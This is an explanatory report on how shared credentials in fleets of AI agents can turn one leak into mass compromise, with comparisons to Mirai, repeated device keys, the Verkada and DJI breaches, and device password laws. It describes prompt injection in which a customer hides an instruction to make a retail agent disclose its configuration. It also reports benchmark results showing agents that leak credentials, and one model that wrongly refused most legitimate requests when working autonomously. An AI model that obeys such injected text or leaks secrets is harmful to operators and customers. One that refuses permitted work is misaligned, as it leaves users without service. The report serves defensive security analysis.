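# Shared secrets in deployed AI agents and the risk of fleet-wide compromise

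## What is a shared secret, and how can one leak reach a whole fleet?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, a database or a payment system. To use those tools, and usually to reach the model itself, the agent must present a secret, such as a password, key or token, that gives whoever holds it access to a system. Companies often run many copies of one agent, and the copies may use the same secret or keep their separate secrets in the same place. One leak can then give an attacker access to many agents or the accounts they use. Internet-connected devices had the same problem earlier, when makers shipped cameras and routers with the same factory password in every unit, and the Mirai malware used such passwords to take over the devices in bulk.

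An instance is one running copy of an agent. A fleet is all the instances that run the same design, whoever operates them. Suppose a retailer runs 1,000 instances of a customer-service agent, all with the same software and model. Each instance handles its own queue of customers, reading messages, looking up orders, sending email and issuing small refunds. If the retailer bought the software from a supplier that also sells to fifty other shops, the fleet includes those shops' agents too. Correlated compromise is the takeover of many instances through one cause, so that their failures are not independent.

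Cryptographers use similar terms for other things. In their textbooks, a "shared secret" is usually a value that two communicating parties both know. "Secret sharing" splits one secret among several holders, for example so that any three of five directors can open a vault together while any two learn nothing about the combination. A thief who copies one agent's key, by contrast, gains everything that the key opens.

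### The path of one request

Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, break an agent's work into six steps. Their text is a draft, which a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a body that writes internet standards, has since adopted. At the retailer the steps look like this:

1. A customer logs in to the shop's website and writes that a kettle arrived broken. The customer's password, or the session token that the website issues after login, is the first secret on the path.
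2. The agent sends the message to the company that runs the model, along with its standing instructions and a description of the available tools. It presents an API key, a long string that a program sends with each request to prove which account it acts for.
3. The model returns text that names a tool and fills in the details: look up this customer's last order. This step needs no new secret.
4. The agent calls the order database and presents a tool token, a secret that lets an agent act in an outside service.
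5. The database returns the order, and the agent passes it to the model. The loop from model to tool and back then repeats for the refund and for the confirmation email, with the API key again each time and a different tool token for each service.
6. The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way.

On this path, the language model picks the action and ordinary program code attaches the token, so the model never needs access to a secret. Kasselman and colleagues require this separation because an attacker could otherwise trick the model into using or disclosing the credentials.

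One agent can hold several credentials. Hartman's *Your AI Agent Is an Easily Confused Deputy* describes an infrastructure agent that reads performance metrics from Amazon's cloud, queries a database, opens tickets in Jira and posts messages in Slack. In the usual setup, it holds four long-lived credentials, and whoever takes over the agent gains access to all four services. A leak can therefore spread across the services that one agent uses and across the instances that share a secret.

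Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). At the retailer, an MCP server would stand between the agent and the order database and translate the agent's requests. The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) text makes authorization optional. Where a remote server uses it, the agent's side must send an access token with every request, and the server must refuse tokens issued for anyone else and must not pass on the tokens it receives. If the database also requires a login, the server needs its own secret for that, so one tool call involves two secrets. A server that runs on the same machine as the agent and exchanges data with it directly should instead take its credentials from the environment, the settings a program receives when it starts. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that an MCP deployment rarely involves just one user and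 one application, since the trust relationships may cross several systems and organisations.

The path may also include an AI gateway or a secret store. An AI gateway is a server between applications and model providers that holds the providers' keys and forwards requests. Hartman notes that LiteLLM, a widely used gateway, exists to hold keys for dozens of AI services. The retailer's agents would send the gateway a key that works only there, and the gateway would add the provider's key. A secret store holds many secrets and hands them out or uses them on request. For example, the Token Vault of the identity company Auth0 does this for the tokens of services such as Google and Slack. Both components move secrets out of the individual agent, but the agent must still prove to the gateway or the store that it may use them.

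### Why a stolen token works

Most of the keys and tokens on this path are bearer tokens. *RFC 6750* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), the internet standard for using them, defines a bearer token as one that any party possessing it can use in any way that any other party in possession can, without having to prove control of a cryptographic key. In practice, the program puts the word "Bearer" and then the token in the header of its request, and the server checks that the token is genuine, current and valid for the requested resource. The server does not check whether the sender is the party the token was issued to.

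The standard does require the connection to support encryption and the issuer to protect the token's contents against alteration, for instance with a digital signature. Encryption keeps an eavesdropper from reading the token in transit, and the signature keeps a forger from making a new one. Neither stops someone who already has a copy, because the signature shows who issued the token but not who is presenting it. The thief's request can be identical to the owner's. In a proof-of-possession scheme, the client also keeps a private key to itself and uses it to sign material that the server can check, so a copied token is useless without the key.

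API keys work like this too. OpenAI accepts its keys as bearer credentials and tells customers to keep them on their own servers. It warns that if a key is exposed in a browser or phone app, others can make requests on the owner's behalf, run up charges and possibly reach account data. Ganesan (2026) adds in *Agent Authenticator* that a thief can use such secrets from any machine, for anything they permit. Expiry limits the damage. The sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard lasts 3,600 seconds, so a thief would have an hour at most, unless they also took the longer-lived refresh token. Static API keys typically last much longer. Kasselman and colleagues call them an antipattern for agent identity because they aren't tied to a cryptographic key, don't identify the agent making the call and are hard to replace.

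When many instances use one key, the owner also cannot tell who did what. In Auth0's *API Keys and AI Agents* (2025), Will Johnson gives the example of a deleted database record. The log shows only the shared key's name, so nobody can trace the deletion to a user or a request. Auth0 sells a product that addresses this problem, but OpenAI, which has nothing to sell here, gives similar advice. Its *Can I share my API key with my teammate/coworker?* discourages sharing a personal key even among trusted colleagues, partly because sharing makes usage harder to track.

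The usual response to a leak is rotation, which means replacing the secret with a new one and cancelling the old one. Cloudflare's *What is secrets management?* explains that a secret is more likely to leak the longer it stays in use, so careful operators also rotate on a schedule. An OpenAI key stops working within a few seconds of being cancelled, but delivering the new key is harder. If the retailer's 1,000 agents share a key, the retailer has to get the new one to all of them before it cancels the old one, or its whole customer service stops. The thief can keep using the old key until it is cancelled.

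### How a secret gets out

A secret can leak from an agent in more places than from an ordinary program. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) follows a secret through five stages. First, someone introduces it, for example by pasting an API key into a chat or writing it into the agent's instructions. Second, the system copies it into conversation history, logs, memory stores, generated code and error messages, all of which are meant to retain information. Third, a trigger such as an attack or a model's mistake exposes one of the copies or causes the secret to be misused. Fourth, the token's privileges determine what an attacker can do with it. Fifth, a long-lived token keeps working outside the original agent long after the conversation has ended.

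Unlike other software, agents can leak a secret through prompt injection, which happens when an agent wrongly obeys text in a document, message or web page as an instruction. For example, a customer of the retailer might hide an instruction in a complaint for the agent to put its configuration in the reply. According to Ganesan, all the untrusted text that agents read as part of their job is a potential command. Malicious software on the same machine can also read a key from a file without involving the model.

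*CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of credential leakage in agents, found leaks in every model it covered. When tasks directed the agent to act, leak rates ranged from 19.9% to 76.7%. Rates fell for every model when the agents worked autonomously, but much of this caution also blocked legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2% to 1.8%, while the share of legitimate requests it wrongly refused rose from 6.6% to 88.3%. Keeping the secret out of the model's reach is more dependable, although Kenney and colleagues warn that an agent that cannot see the secret can still take harmful actions that its access permits.

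### Four kinds of sharing

How far a leak spreads depends on what the instances share. In the simplest case, every unit has the same default or hardcoded credential. A default credential is a password or key that the maker sets to the same value in every unit and that stays the same until someone changes it. A hardcoded credential is written into the software, and the user cannot change it. Suppose the retailer's supplier ships every copy of its agent software with the same administrator password. A thief who finds it in any copy, or in the manual, can control all 1,000 agents, as well as any other shop's agents that still use the password and are reachable over the network. Giving each unit a different password may not help if the passwords are predictable. Some router makers derived each unit's password from its hardware address using a fixed formula, and attackers who worked out the formula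 could compute every password.

Agents more typically share one live key across many instances. The operator creates the key for its own account, so it differs from other companies' keys, but all of the operator's agents use it. Such sharing can be deliberate. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lets customers link a key to a service account when several users are to share it. Carleton (2026) writes in *Workload Authorization Grant* that companies now create agents per channel, repository or software pipeline, and that the people who create them usually lack the authority to issue credentials. Deployments therefore "collapse to a single credential shared across all agents". This is an engineer's observation in an early draft and is not based on a count. At the retailer, a thief with the shared database token can read or change whatever that token covers, which may be the orders of every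 customer. The thief can use the account that all the agents work through, but does not control the agents themselves.

The retailer could instead give each agent its own key and keep all 1,000 in one secret store, or leave them with one supplier. A key stolen from a single agent then opens only what that agent could reach, and the retailer can cancel it without disturbing the other 999. But a thief who breaks into the store may gain all 1,000 keys at once. If the store belongs to a supplier, it also holds the keys of the supplier's other customers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications, disclosed in 2024 that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets its users had stored for their applications, and it advised affected users to replace them. Kenney and colleagues note that the disclosure does not show that the intruders took or used every secret, but the users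 still had to treat their keys as exposed.

Agents can also have the same model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Shared weights are a common cause of failure, but they are not a login secret. Nobody presents them to a server to gain access, many developers publish theirs for anyone to download, and a thief who copied the retailer's model would still have no way into its order database. However, agents with identical weights behave alike on identical input, so a hidden instruction that fools one of the retailer's agents may well fool the others, giving the attacker a method that can work 1,000 times. The attacker still has to get the text in front of each agent, and the result can vary with an agent's instructions, its tools and the randomness with which models usually choose their words. Since a new password would not help, the retailer would have to change the model, filter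 what the agents read or restrict what they are allowed to do.

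## What did default and hardcoded credentials do to connected devices?

In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers, at first by trying a list of 62 factory logins. Its operators controlled the hijacked devices as a single network, called a botnet, and used it for distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it can no longer respond. Changing the factory password would have kept the original Mirai out of a device. Other devices had flaws that a new password could not fix, such as encryption keys built into their software or a support login at the manufacturer that gave access to many customers' cameras.

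### How Mirai spread

An infected device sent short probes to random internet addresses to find machines that accepted remote logins through Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a computer with typed commands. When it found one, it tried ten username and password pairs picked at random from the list of 62. If a pair worked, the device reported the address and login to a server the attackers ran. A separate program then logged in and installed the malware, and the new bot began searching for other devices to infect.

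Mirai's bots tried ten of the 62 username and password pairs on their list each time they visited a device. These attempts often failed, but the bots returned to try again. If they picked the ten pairs at random with equal probability and without repeats, a device that accepted one of the 62 had about a 16% chance of being compromised on each visit and about an 83% chance of being compromised within ten visits. To target another camera model, the attackers only had to add its factory login to the list.

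Antonakakis, April and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, reconstructed the outbreak from seven months of data. Their main instrument was a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million internet addresses that they monitored for incoming probes. Mirai was easy to recognise because every probe carried its target's address in a field that normally holds a random number. Chance would have produced about 86 such packets in the whole dataset, but the telescope received 116.2 billion.

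The probes came from 55.4 million addresses, far more than the number of infected devices, because home connections often change address. The researchers therefore counted only devices scanning at the start of each hour. They also collected 1,028 malware samples, some of them with decoy devices. The internet company Akamai posed as a bot to record the operators' commands, and Akamai, Google and Dyn supplied data from attacks.

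Mirai began spreading on 1 August 2016. Within a minute 834 devices were scanning, within ten minutes it had infected 11,000, and within 20 hours it had infected 64,500. Antonakakis and colleagues put the initial doubling time at about 75 minutes, slower than earlier computer worms such as Code Red (37 minutes) and Blaster (9 minutes). Growth then slowed further, with infections doubling fewer than three times between the ten-minute and 20-hour marks.

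In September the botnet settled at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices. It briefly reached 600,000 at the end of November, after a new variant exploited a flaw in the remote management of home routers. The peak is often attributed entirely to default passwords, but the lower range is a better estimate of how large the botnet grew through them alone.

To learn what the devices were, the researchers matched infected addresses with device responses to internet-wide scans. They could identify 31.5% of these responses, most of which came from security cameras, video recorders and consumer routers. Dahua, Huawei, ZTE, Cisco, ZyXEL and MikroTik made the most identifiable devices. The proportions are rough because Mirai shut down some of the services that scans could have used to recognise devices.

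On 21 October 2016, one group of operators attacked Dyn, a company that translated website names into internet addresses for its customers. The attack disrupted access to Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit and Twitter. About 71% of the roughly 107,000 addresses that took part also appeared in the telescope as Mirai bots, so other machines may have taken part too. The operators also sent commands against PlayStation, Xbox and other gaming services that day. Antonakakis and colleagues think gaming was the real target and Dyn's other customers were hit incidentally.

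### Keys repeated across devices

Many devices also contain a private key, a secret number that the device uses to prove its identity over encrypted connections, mainly TLS for web pages and SSH for remote logins. If every unit of a model has the same private key, an attacker can extract it from the firmware (the device's built-in software) and pose as any other unit. An administrator who logs in to the impostor gives the attacker the password. With some older kinds of connection, an eavesdropper who has the key can also decrypt recorded traffic.

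*Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012) measured how common this was by scanning every public IPv4 address. The scans collected keys from 12.8 million TLS hosts in October 2011 and 10.2 million SSH hosts in early 2012. About 61% of the TLS hosts shared a key with another host, but most of this sharing was harmless. For example, hosting companies often use one key on many addresses, and Google used one for several of its own domains.

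Excluding the harmless cases left 714,243 TLS hosts (5.57%). Of these, 670,391 appeared to still use the manufacturer's default key or certificate, including 90,779 consumer routers of a single model that all shared one certificate. For SSH, 981,166 hosts (9.60%) remained, but the researchers usually could not tell whether the cause was default keys or poor randomness.

A device with poor randomness generates its own key but has too little unpredictable data to make that key unique. A router that generates a key just after its first start has no keystrokes and perhaps no disk activity to draw on. Heninger and colleagues imitated these conditions on a Linux computer, started it 1,000 times, and found that the supposedly random output was entirely predictable when the SSH server would start.

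Even keys that looked different could fall together. A public key in the RSA system contains a large number N, the product of two secret primes. Suppose two devices start in the same state and choose the same first prime p, but a tick of the clock gives them different second primes:

N₁ = p × q₁ and N₂ = p × q₂

A computer can find p, the greatest common divisor of the two numbers, in microseconds. Dividing each number by p then gives q₁ and q₂, which reveal both private keys, even though no publicly known method could factor either number alone at the usual length of 1,024 bits. Comparing 11 million keys pair by pair would have taken 30 years, but a faster algorithm did it in 1.3 hours for about $5 of rented computing. The researchers obtained the private keys of 64,081 TLS hosts. In one case, IBM's management cards used only nine primes, so 576 devices had only 36 possible keys among them.

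Heninger and colleagues had worked from network data, but the security company SEC Consult started from device firmware in its 2015 study *House of Keys*, so it could name the products and had the private keys. According to eWeek, Stefan Viehböck examined more than 4,000 devices from 70 vendors and estimated that key reuse affected about 900 products from 50 of them. He found more than 580 distinct private keys and looked for them in internet-wide scans. About 150 were in use on 3.2 million web hosts, more than 9% of all web hosts offering encrypted connections, and about 80 were in use on 0.9 million SSH hosts, more than 6% of all SSH hosts.

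The same key could appear in devices from different brands because manufacturers build on the same components. One certificate came from chipmaker Broadcom's software development kit, and 500,000 devices still used it when SEC Consult returned to the subject in *House Of Keys* (2016). By then the number of web hosts with known private keys had risen 40% in nine months, to 4.5 million. SEC Consult then published the keys, reasoning that any determined attacker could extract them from public firmware anyway.

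### When the maker's own systems open the devices

A camera can have a strong, unique password and still be open to anyone who controls the maker's support system. Verkada, which sells security cameras managed over the internet, had a server for bulk maintenance, such as adjusting image settings when a customer asked, according to its *Security Update* (2021). In March 2021 attackers found the server exposed to the internet because of a misconfiguration. The server held administrator credentials for the support staff's web interface, and the attackers used these to open customers' cameras as if they were the customers, regardless of the customers' own passwords, according to Verkada's incident report, *Summary* (2021).

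SDM's *Data Breach by Hackers Affects 150,000 Verkada Security Cameras* (2021) repeated the widely reported figure of 150,000 cameras, which came from a Bloomberg report. Verkada later gave a much lower count. It found that the attackers had accessed video or images from 97 of its roughly 6,000 customers, 68 through the support interface and 29 through files on the maintenance server. The 68 organisations had 4,530 cameras, which Verkada calls a worst case because the figure includes cameras for which the attackers' browser may have loaded only a small preview. This figure covers only what the attackers may have viewed, and the credentials could have given them access to far more. It also comes from Verkada itself, though the company had the security firm FireEye/Mandiant investigate the breach.

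One of the customers was the internet company Cloudflare, which published a timeline in *About the March 8 & 9, 2021 Verkada camera hack* (2021). The intruders entered its cameras at 14:51 UTC on 8 March and downloaded three archived videos that night. Cloudflare learned of the intrusion from a reporter at 17:50 the next day, 27 hours after it began. Verkada learned of the breach at about the same time and cut off the attackers within two hours. The central login had exposed many customers at once, but Verkada could also close it in one place, whereas a key in the firmware of 90,000 routers has to be replaced on every router.

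In 2026 DJI had a similar problem with its robot vacuums, without any stolen administrator login. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller. He used Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and extracted the token that proved he could access his own device. The servers then gave him data from about 7,000 vacuums. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* (2026) describes a live demonstration in which his laptop catalogued 6,700 devices in 24 countries within nine minutes. Using only the serial number of a vacuum that the reporter's colleague was testing, Azdoufal could see which room it was cleaning and retrieve an accurate floor plan of the home.

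Azdoufal told The Verge that he had earlier been able to steer other people's vacuums and watch and listen through them, and that he had tested this with a friend. DJI had restricted that access before the demonstration, so the reporter could not confirm his claim on the colleague's machine. DJI acknowledged a fault in how its servers checked permissions and said the fault could in theory have exposed live video.

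Each owner had a separate token, so this was not a shared secret in the ordinary sense. The servers accepted Azdoufal's token as genuine but did not limit it to the vacuum he owned, so one customer's token worked like a master key. Encryption did not help because Azdoufal was reading the messages as a logged-in user. A company that gives each of its AI agents a separate token could make the same mistake if the service behind them does not check what each token is allowed to access.

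DJI fixed the fault on its servers with two updates, on 8 and 10 February, and owners did not have to do anything. The first update missed some servers. DJI told The Verge that the problem was solved, but about half an hour later the demonstration showed that it was not. DJI writes in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the fault in an internal review in late January, before two researchers reported it, and that it saw no evidence of misuse. Azdoufal doubts that DJI found it first. DroneXL's *Sammy Hacked 7,000 ROMO Vacuums. DJI Paid Him* (2026) reports that DJI later confirmed a $30,000 payment to a researcher for one discovery, and that by late February it had fixed a separate flaw that let people view the camera without its PIN.

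Azdoufal works with AI but is not a security professional. In *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, Lichtenberg (2026) takes the case as a sign that coding tools now let people with less technical knowledge find and exploit such flaws. If so, makers can rely less on obscure protocols to protect their devices.

### Why the flaws lasted

Device makers did not pay for most of the damage. Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of Mirai's infections, while about half of its targets were in the United States. A camera that helped knock Dyn offline could keep working for its owner, who had no reason to complain to the shop or switch brands. Because the cost fell on outsiders, which economists call an externality, makers had little commercial reason to spend money on a different password for each unit. Several governments have since passed laws on device passwords.

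Vendors also shared credentials for convenience. SEC Consult found one certificate on 49,000 devices that used software from Aruba Networks, a maker of business networking equipment. Browsers trusted this certificate, so an attacker with its private key could impersonate the devices without triggering a warning. Jon Green of Aruba wrote that the company had accepted the argument that certificates were too complicated for most customers, and that those who cared about security could replace the default. He had come to think this did customers a disservice. SEC Consult told Aruba about the certificate in May 2015, but it appears to have been revoked only around September 2016. Aruba decided to give each device its own certificate in future.

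Even makers willing to fix their devices often could not get the fix onto those already sold. SEC Consult worked with CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, to inform about 50 vendors. In CERT/CC's note on the repeated keys, Land (2015) wrote that in most cases the centre knew of no practical solution. Some products were too old to receive patches, and owners rarely installed available patches. SEC Consult advised users to replace the keys themselves. It added that some products do not allow this, that internet providers often withhold the necessary permissions, and that ordinary home users cannot be expected to know how.

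In November 2016, a Mirai variant attacked Deutsche Telekom customers through a flaw in their routers' remote management. The company used automatic updates to patch the routers quickly, with little work for customers, and the number of infected devices soon fell. Antonakakis and colleagues conclude from this that makers need a way to update devices, and that they have to secure it well because attackers can use it too.

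Owners seldom knew their devices were infected. A camera or router has no screen to show a warning, and a network operator who spots an infected device usually has no way to contact its owner. Mirai also used little bandwidth when searching for new devices to infect, with most bots scanning at an estimated rate below 250 bytes per second, though the researchers consider this an underestimate. Restarting a device removed the malware but left the factory password in place, so Mirai could infect it again.

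Problems that owners could see had more effect. The number of devices made by Ubiquiti, a network equipment company, that were reachable from the internet fell by 62%, from 1.1 million to 410,000, in the nine months to September 2016. SEC Consult thinks the likely cause was a series of botnets that exploited weak passwords and software flaws and may have forced customers to put their devices behind firewalls.

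After the 2012 study, several vendors published warnings and the Linux developers fixed the weakness in how the system generated random numbers at start-up. *Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, 2016) still found the problem widespread four years later. *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices*, by the security-rating company Bitsight, reports a steep decline since then. In samples of 10 million RSA keys, it found more than 20,000 that shared a prime in 2015 and just over 1,200 in 2021. Most of the affected devices still online were models that earlier studies had already named, which suggests that makers largely fixed new products while the old ones stayed in use.

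Keys that makers copy into many products have proved harder to get rid of than the keys with poor randomness in Bitsight's figures. *PKfail* (2024), a LABScon conference presentation, examined 80,000 images of the firmware that starts personal computers, covering every major vendor and more than ten years. About 10% of the images contained keys that were never meant for finished products, and the proportion was still 8% among images from the last four years. There were only 22 such keys, and at least one public report had described the problem in 2016.

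### How device botnets spread now

Antonakakis and colleagues expected attackers to turn to software flaws once devices had random default passwords, and this is largely what happened with the large botnets of 2025 and 2026. Aisuru, which grew out of Mirai's published code, takes over routers, cameras and video recorders. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in October 2025 that its operators look for devices with outdated firmware or factory-default settings, so default logins still play some part. In 2025 the operators also broke into the update server of the router maker Totolink and used it to spread their malware, so a router could be infected by installing an update.

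Kimwolf, a related botnet, had infected more than two million devices by early 2026, according to Krebs and the security company Synthient. Most were cheap Android TV boxes, many of which came with a debugging service that accepted commands without a password. Home routers normally shield these boxes from the internet, but Kimwolf's operators reached them through residential proxy networks, which route customers' traffic through other people's home connections.

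The FBI warned in June 2025 that the criminals behind the BadBox 2.0 botnet were loading malware onto TV boxes, projectors and digital picture frames before sale, or hiding it in apps that buyers had to download during set-up. Google, which sued the botnet's operators in July 2025, said the botnet included more than ten million devices.

These accounts do not break down infections by method, so the share that still depends on default logins is unknown. Nearly all of Mirai's infections in September 2016 depended on them, and the share is probably much smaller now. A unique password for every unit would still block one of Aisuru's routes of infection, but it would not have helped devices that had an unprotected debugging service or malware installed at the factory.

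## Did rules against default passwords work?

California, the United Kingdom and the European Union have adopted rules against selling connected devices that share one factory password. A device that follows these rules would have resisted the list of logins that the original Mirai used to spread. It is much less certain how far the rules have cut the number of devices that still accept a factory login. The clearest measured improvements in device security either came before the laws or involved flaws that the laws do not mention.

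### What manufacturers have to do

The earliest of these laws is the California Legislature's *Information privacy* (2018), better known as SB-327. Since 1 January 2020, it has required manufacturers to equip every connected device sold in the state with "reasonable" security features that suit the device and the information it handles. If people can log in to a device from outside the local network, its security counts as reasonable if each unit has its own preprogrammed password or the user must create a new login before first getting access.

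Strictly, this is a safe harbour and not a ban, since a maker could argue that some other feature is also reasonable. Both designs remain subject to the general duty, so it is open to dispute whether a unique password is enough. Pivot Point Security, a consultancy, spoke with a number of manufacturers who thought a unique password was enough, and strongly disagreed with them.

SB-327 does not expressly require passwords to be hard to guess, so unique passwords computed from each device's hardware address may satisfy it. The law also exempts companies that only buy finished devices and put their own brand on them, so the responsible manufacturer may be a factory abroad. Only government lawyers, such as the Attorney General and district attorneys, can enforce the law, so the owner of a hijacked camera cannot sue under it.

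ETSI, a European standards body, wrote more detailed rules in its standard EN 303 645, last revised in September 2024. *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2024) is meant to protect against elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, not against prolonged or sophisticated ones. Under provision 5.1, once a device has left its factory state, each password must be unique to the device or chosen by the user. Makers must also generate preinstalled passwords in a way that resists automated attacks. ETSI's counterexamples are numbered passwords, such as "password1" and "password2", and passwords with an obvious link to the hardware address. Most devices must also make repeated guessing impracticable.

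Provision 5.4 covers embedded secrets, which owners usually cannot change. The companion specification, TS 103 645 (ETSI, 2024), forbids manufacturers from hardcoding critical security parameters, such as passwords and secret keys, in a device's source code, because anyone who takes the software apart can find them. Its examples include API keys that give access to sensitive functions in a remote service. The secrets that protect software updates and the device's communication with its online services must differ from unit to unit because, according to ETSI, a single disclosed global secret can enable attacks on many other devices and the creation of botnets. The manufacturer's public key, which devices use to check that an update is genuine, can be the same on every device because it is not a secret.

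Manufacturers can follow the ETSI standard EN 303 645 voluntarily, according to *Consumer IoT* by Germany's federal cybersecurity office (BSI). The UK made part of the standard binding through *The Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure (Security Requirements for Relevant Connectable Products)* regulations (2023), which took effect on 29 April 2024. Like the standard, the regulations require a password to be either unique to each device or set by the user. A unique password must not follow a counter or come from public information. The maker may derive it from a serial number only with encryption or keyed hashing that meets good industry practice.

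A manufacturer automatically satisfies the UK rule if it follows ETSI's provisions on unique and randomised passwords, or if its product holds a current label from Japan's JC-STAR STAR-1 scheme or Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme. The regulations contain only two other security requirements: makers must publish a way to report security problems, and they must publish how long they will provide security updates, a period they choose themselves. The regulations largely exempt some products, including medical devices, smart meters, electric-vehicle charge points and desktop computers. Unlike California, the UK also places duties on importers and distributors. *Regulations*, from the Office for Product Safety and Standards (OPSS), the UK's product regulator, summarises these duties.

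The EU regulates default passwords through its rules on radio equipment, which cover products with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or mobile connections. Since August 2025, these rules have required internet-connected radio equipment not to harm networks or misuse their resources. *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), a standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC known as EN 18031-1, requires a factory password to be strong and unique to the unit, or the device to force the user to change it by the first use. Makers do not have to use the standard, but authorities presume that a product which meets it also meets the law.

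EN 18031-1 also contains a note that the user can choose to have no password. The European Commission (2025) objected that a device with this option would not properly address the risks of unauthorised access. A maker that offers the option therefore cannot rely on the standard alone to show that its device meets the law.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of products with digital elements. It requires a secure default configuration and protection against unauthorised access, but most of its duties do not apply until 11 December 2027. Makers have had to report exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). *Old Products, New Obligations* (2026), by the law firm Morrison & Foerster, notes that the reporting duties extend to products already on the market.

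The standards that will detail the Act's security requirements are arriving late. The generic security standard was still a draft in March 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC (2026), and ETSI's *EN 304 627* (2026), which covers routers, modems and switches, had only reached the enquiry stage in July. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives 18 November 2026 as the date of the first finished standard, about a year before manufacturers have to comply.

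US federal agencies have relied mainly on guidance. In 2020 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published NISTIR 8259A, a voluntary list of security capabilities for connected devices that includes restricting access to authorised users. In December 2023 the cybersecurity agency CISA urged manufacturers to stop shipping products with default passwords instead of relying on customers to change them. The Federal Communications Commission approved a voluntary label for consumer devices, the US Cyber Trust Mark, in March 2024. UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the programme, withdrew in December 2025.

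### How far the law covers shared keys

UK law adopted ETSI's rule on passwords but not its rule on embedded secrets. The regulations exclude cryptographic keys and API keys from their definition of "passwords". A manufacturer could therefore put the same private key in every router, or the same API key in every camera, without breaking the UK password rule. ETSI's provision against hardcoding such keys in source code is voluntary.

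California's law lists two designs, both for logins, and does not mention keys. A prosecutor could argue that a key shared by 90,000 routers is not a reasonable security feature, but would have to win that argument under the law's general duty.

The EU went further with EN 18031-1, which requires preinstalled confidential cryptographic keys to be practically unique to each unit. CEN-CENELEC allows units to share a key if it serves only to establish initial trust under conditions controlled by an authorised person or system, or if the product cannot work as intended without it. The guidance gives software updates as an example of a case where a shared key can be acceptable. ETSI, by contrast, requires each unit to have unique secrets for checking updates. The EU exception could be significant because anyone who extracts a shared update secret may be able to tamper with every unit's updates.

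API keys probably fall outside the EU requirement as well. EN 18031-1 defines a confidential cryptographic key as a secret, other than a password, that a cryptographic algorithm or protocol uses. A program normally sends an API key as plain text inside an encrypted connection, and the key plays no part in the encryption. AI agents depend heavily on API keys, but among the device rules described here, only ETSI's voluntary provision clearly covers them.

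The table compares how the three sets of rules treat a shared API key and the kinds of flaws found in connected devices since 2012.

| Flaw | California SB-327 | UK regulations | EU standard EN 18031-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same working password in every unit | Probably forbidden under the general duty | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Password computed from the hardware address | Unique, so possibly allowed | Forbidden without accepted encryption or keyed hashing | Forbidden if easy to derive |
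| Same secret key in every unit | Not named | Outside the password rule | Forbidden, with two exceptions |
| Same API key in every unit | Not named | Outside the password rule | Probably outside the key rule |
| Remote service with no password | Not named | Outside the password rule | Forbidden where the standard requires a login |
| Staff login on the maker's servers | Outside the law | Outside the password rule | Outside the standard |

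The last row describes the 2021 Verkada breach, in which attackers used support staff's credentials to access customers' cameras. Rules about the device could not have prevented it, because the flaw was on Verkada's server. Such rules also could not have prevented the flaw in DJI's robot vacuum system, where each owner had a separate token but DJI's servers failed to restrict it to one machine.

### What is known about the effect

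It is hard to tell from enforcement records whether makers comply. OPSS can serve a compliance notice, which requires a business to act, or a stop notice, according to its *Consumer connectable product security regulations*. It can also order recalls, and a business that ignores a notice can face a fine. For the six months from October 2025 to March 2026, OPSS grouped its published enforcement actions under construction products and product safety, with no heading for connected devices. This could mean that few products broke the rules, OPSS dealt with problems informally, or it made few checks.

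To measure the effect directly, researchers would have to test over several years whether devices accept factory passwords, and record when and where each model went on sale. An ordinary internet scan can count the devices that offer a login, but it cannot show whether the factory password still works. Researchers would have to try the password, which may be a crime on a stranger's device.

Even a clear fall in the number of vulnerable devices would not prove that a law caused it. The number of Ubiquiti devices reachable from the internet fell by 62% two years before California passed SB-327, and SEC Consult thought this was probably a response to botnet attacks.

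Bitsight measured a steep decline in weak keys between 2015 and 2021, which seems to have come from technical fixes, without a law aimed at the problem. SB-327 was in force for only the last part of that period and does not mention keys. A study that credited a password law with every improvement after 2020 could mistake such technical progress for an effect of the law.

The change in botnets since 2016 is consistent with the rules having worked, but it does not show that they did. The large botnets of 2025 and 2026 get into devices mainly by methods other than default passwords. Attackers would also have switched to those methods if they gave access to more devices. Kimwolf's operators, for example, had little reason to guess passwords because they could enter many TV boxes without one.

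Comparing countries could help separate the causes. Suppose a manufacturer sells similar cameras in Britain and in a country without a password law. If only the British cameras stopped accepting factory logins after April 2024, the law would be the most likely reason. But if the manufacturer complied by building one version for the whole world, both groups would improve together and the comparison would miss the law's effect.

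The rules are also too recent for their full effect to be visible. If households keep a router for eight years and makers sell the same number each year, only about a third of the routers in British homes in December 2026 would have been sold under the UK rule. For the EU radio rules, the share would be about a sixth. Even perfect compliance would therefore have left most devices unchanged. The UK government must publish its first review of the regulations by April 2029, when the same assumptions put the British share at a little over 60%.

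### The argument over a narrow ban

The main advantage of a narrow password ban is that almost anyone can check whether a maker has complied. A regulator, a journalist or a consumer group can buy two cameras, set them up and compare the passwords. If both accept "admin" and neither makes the user choose something else, the maker has broken the rule. A duty to provide "reasonable" security has no such test, as the disagreement between Pivot Point Security and the manufacturers over SB-327 shows.

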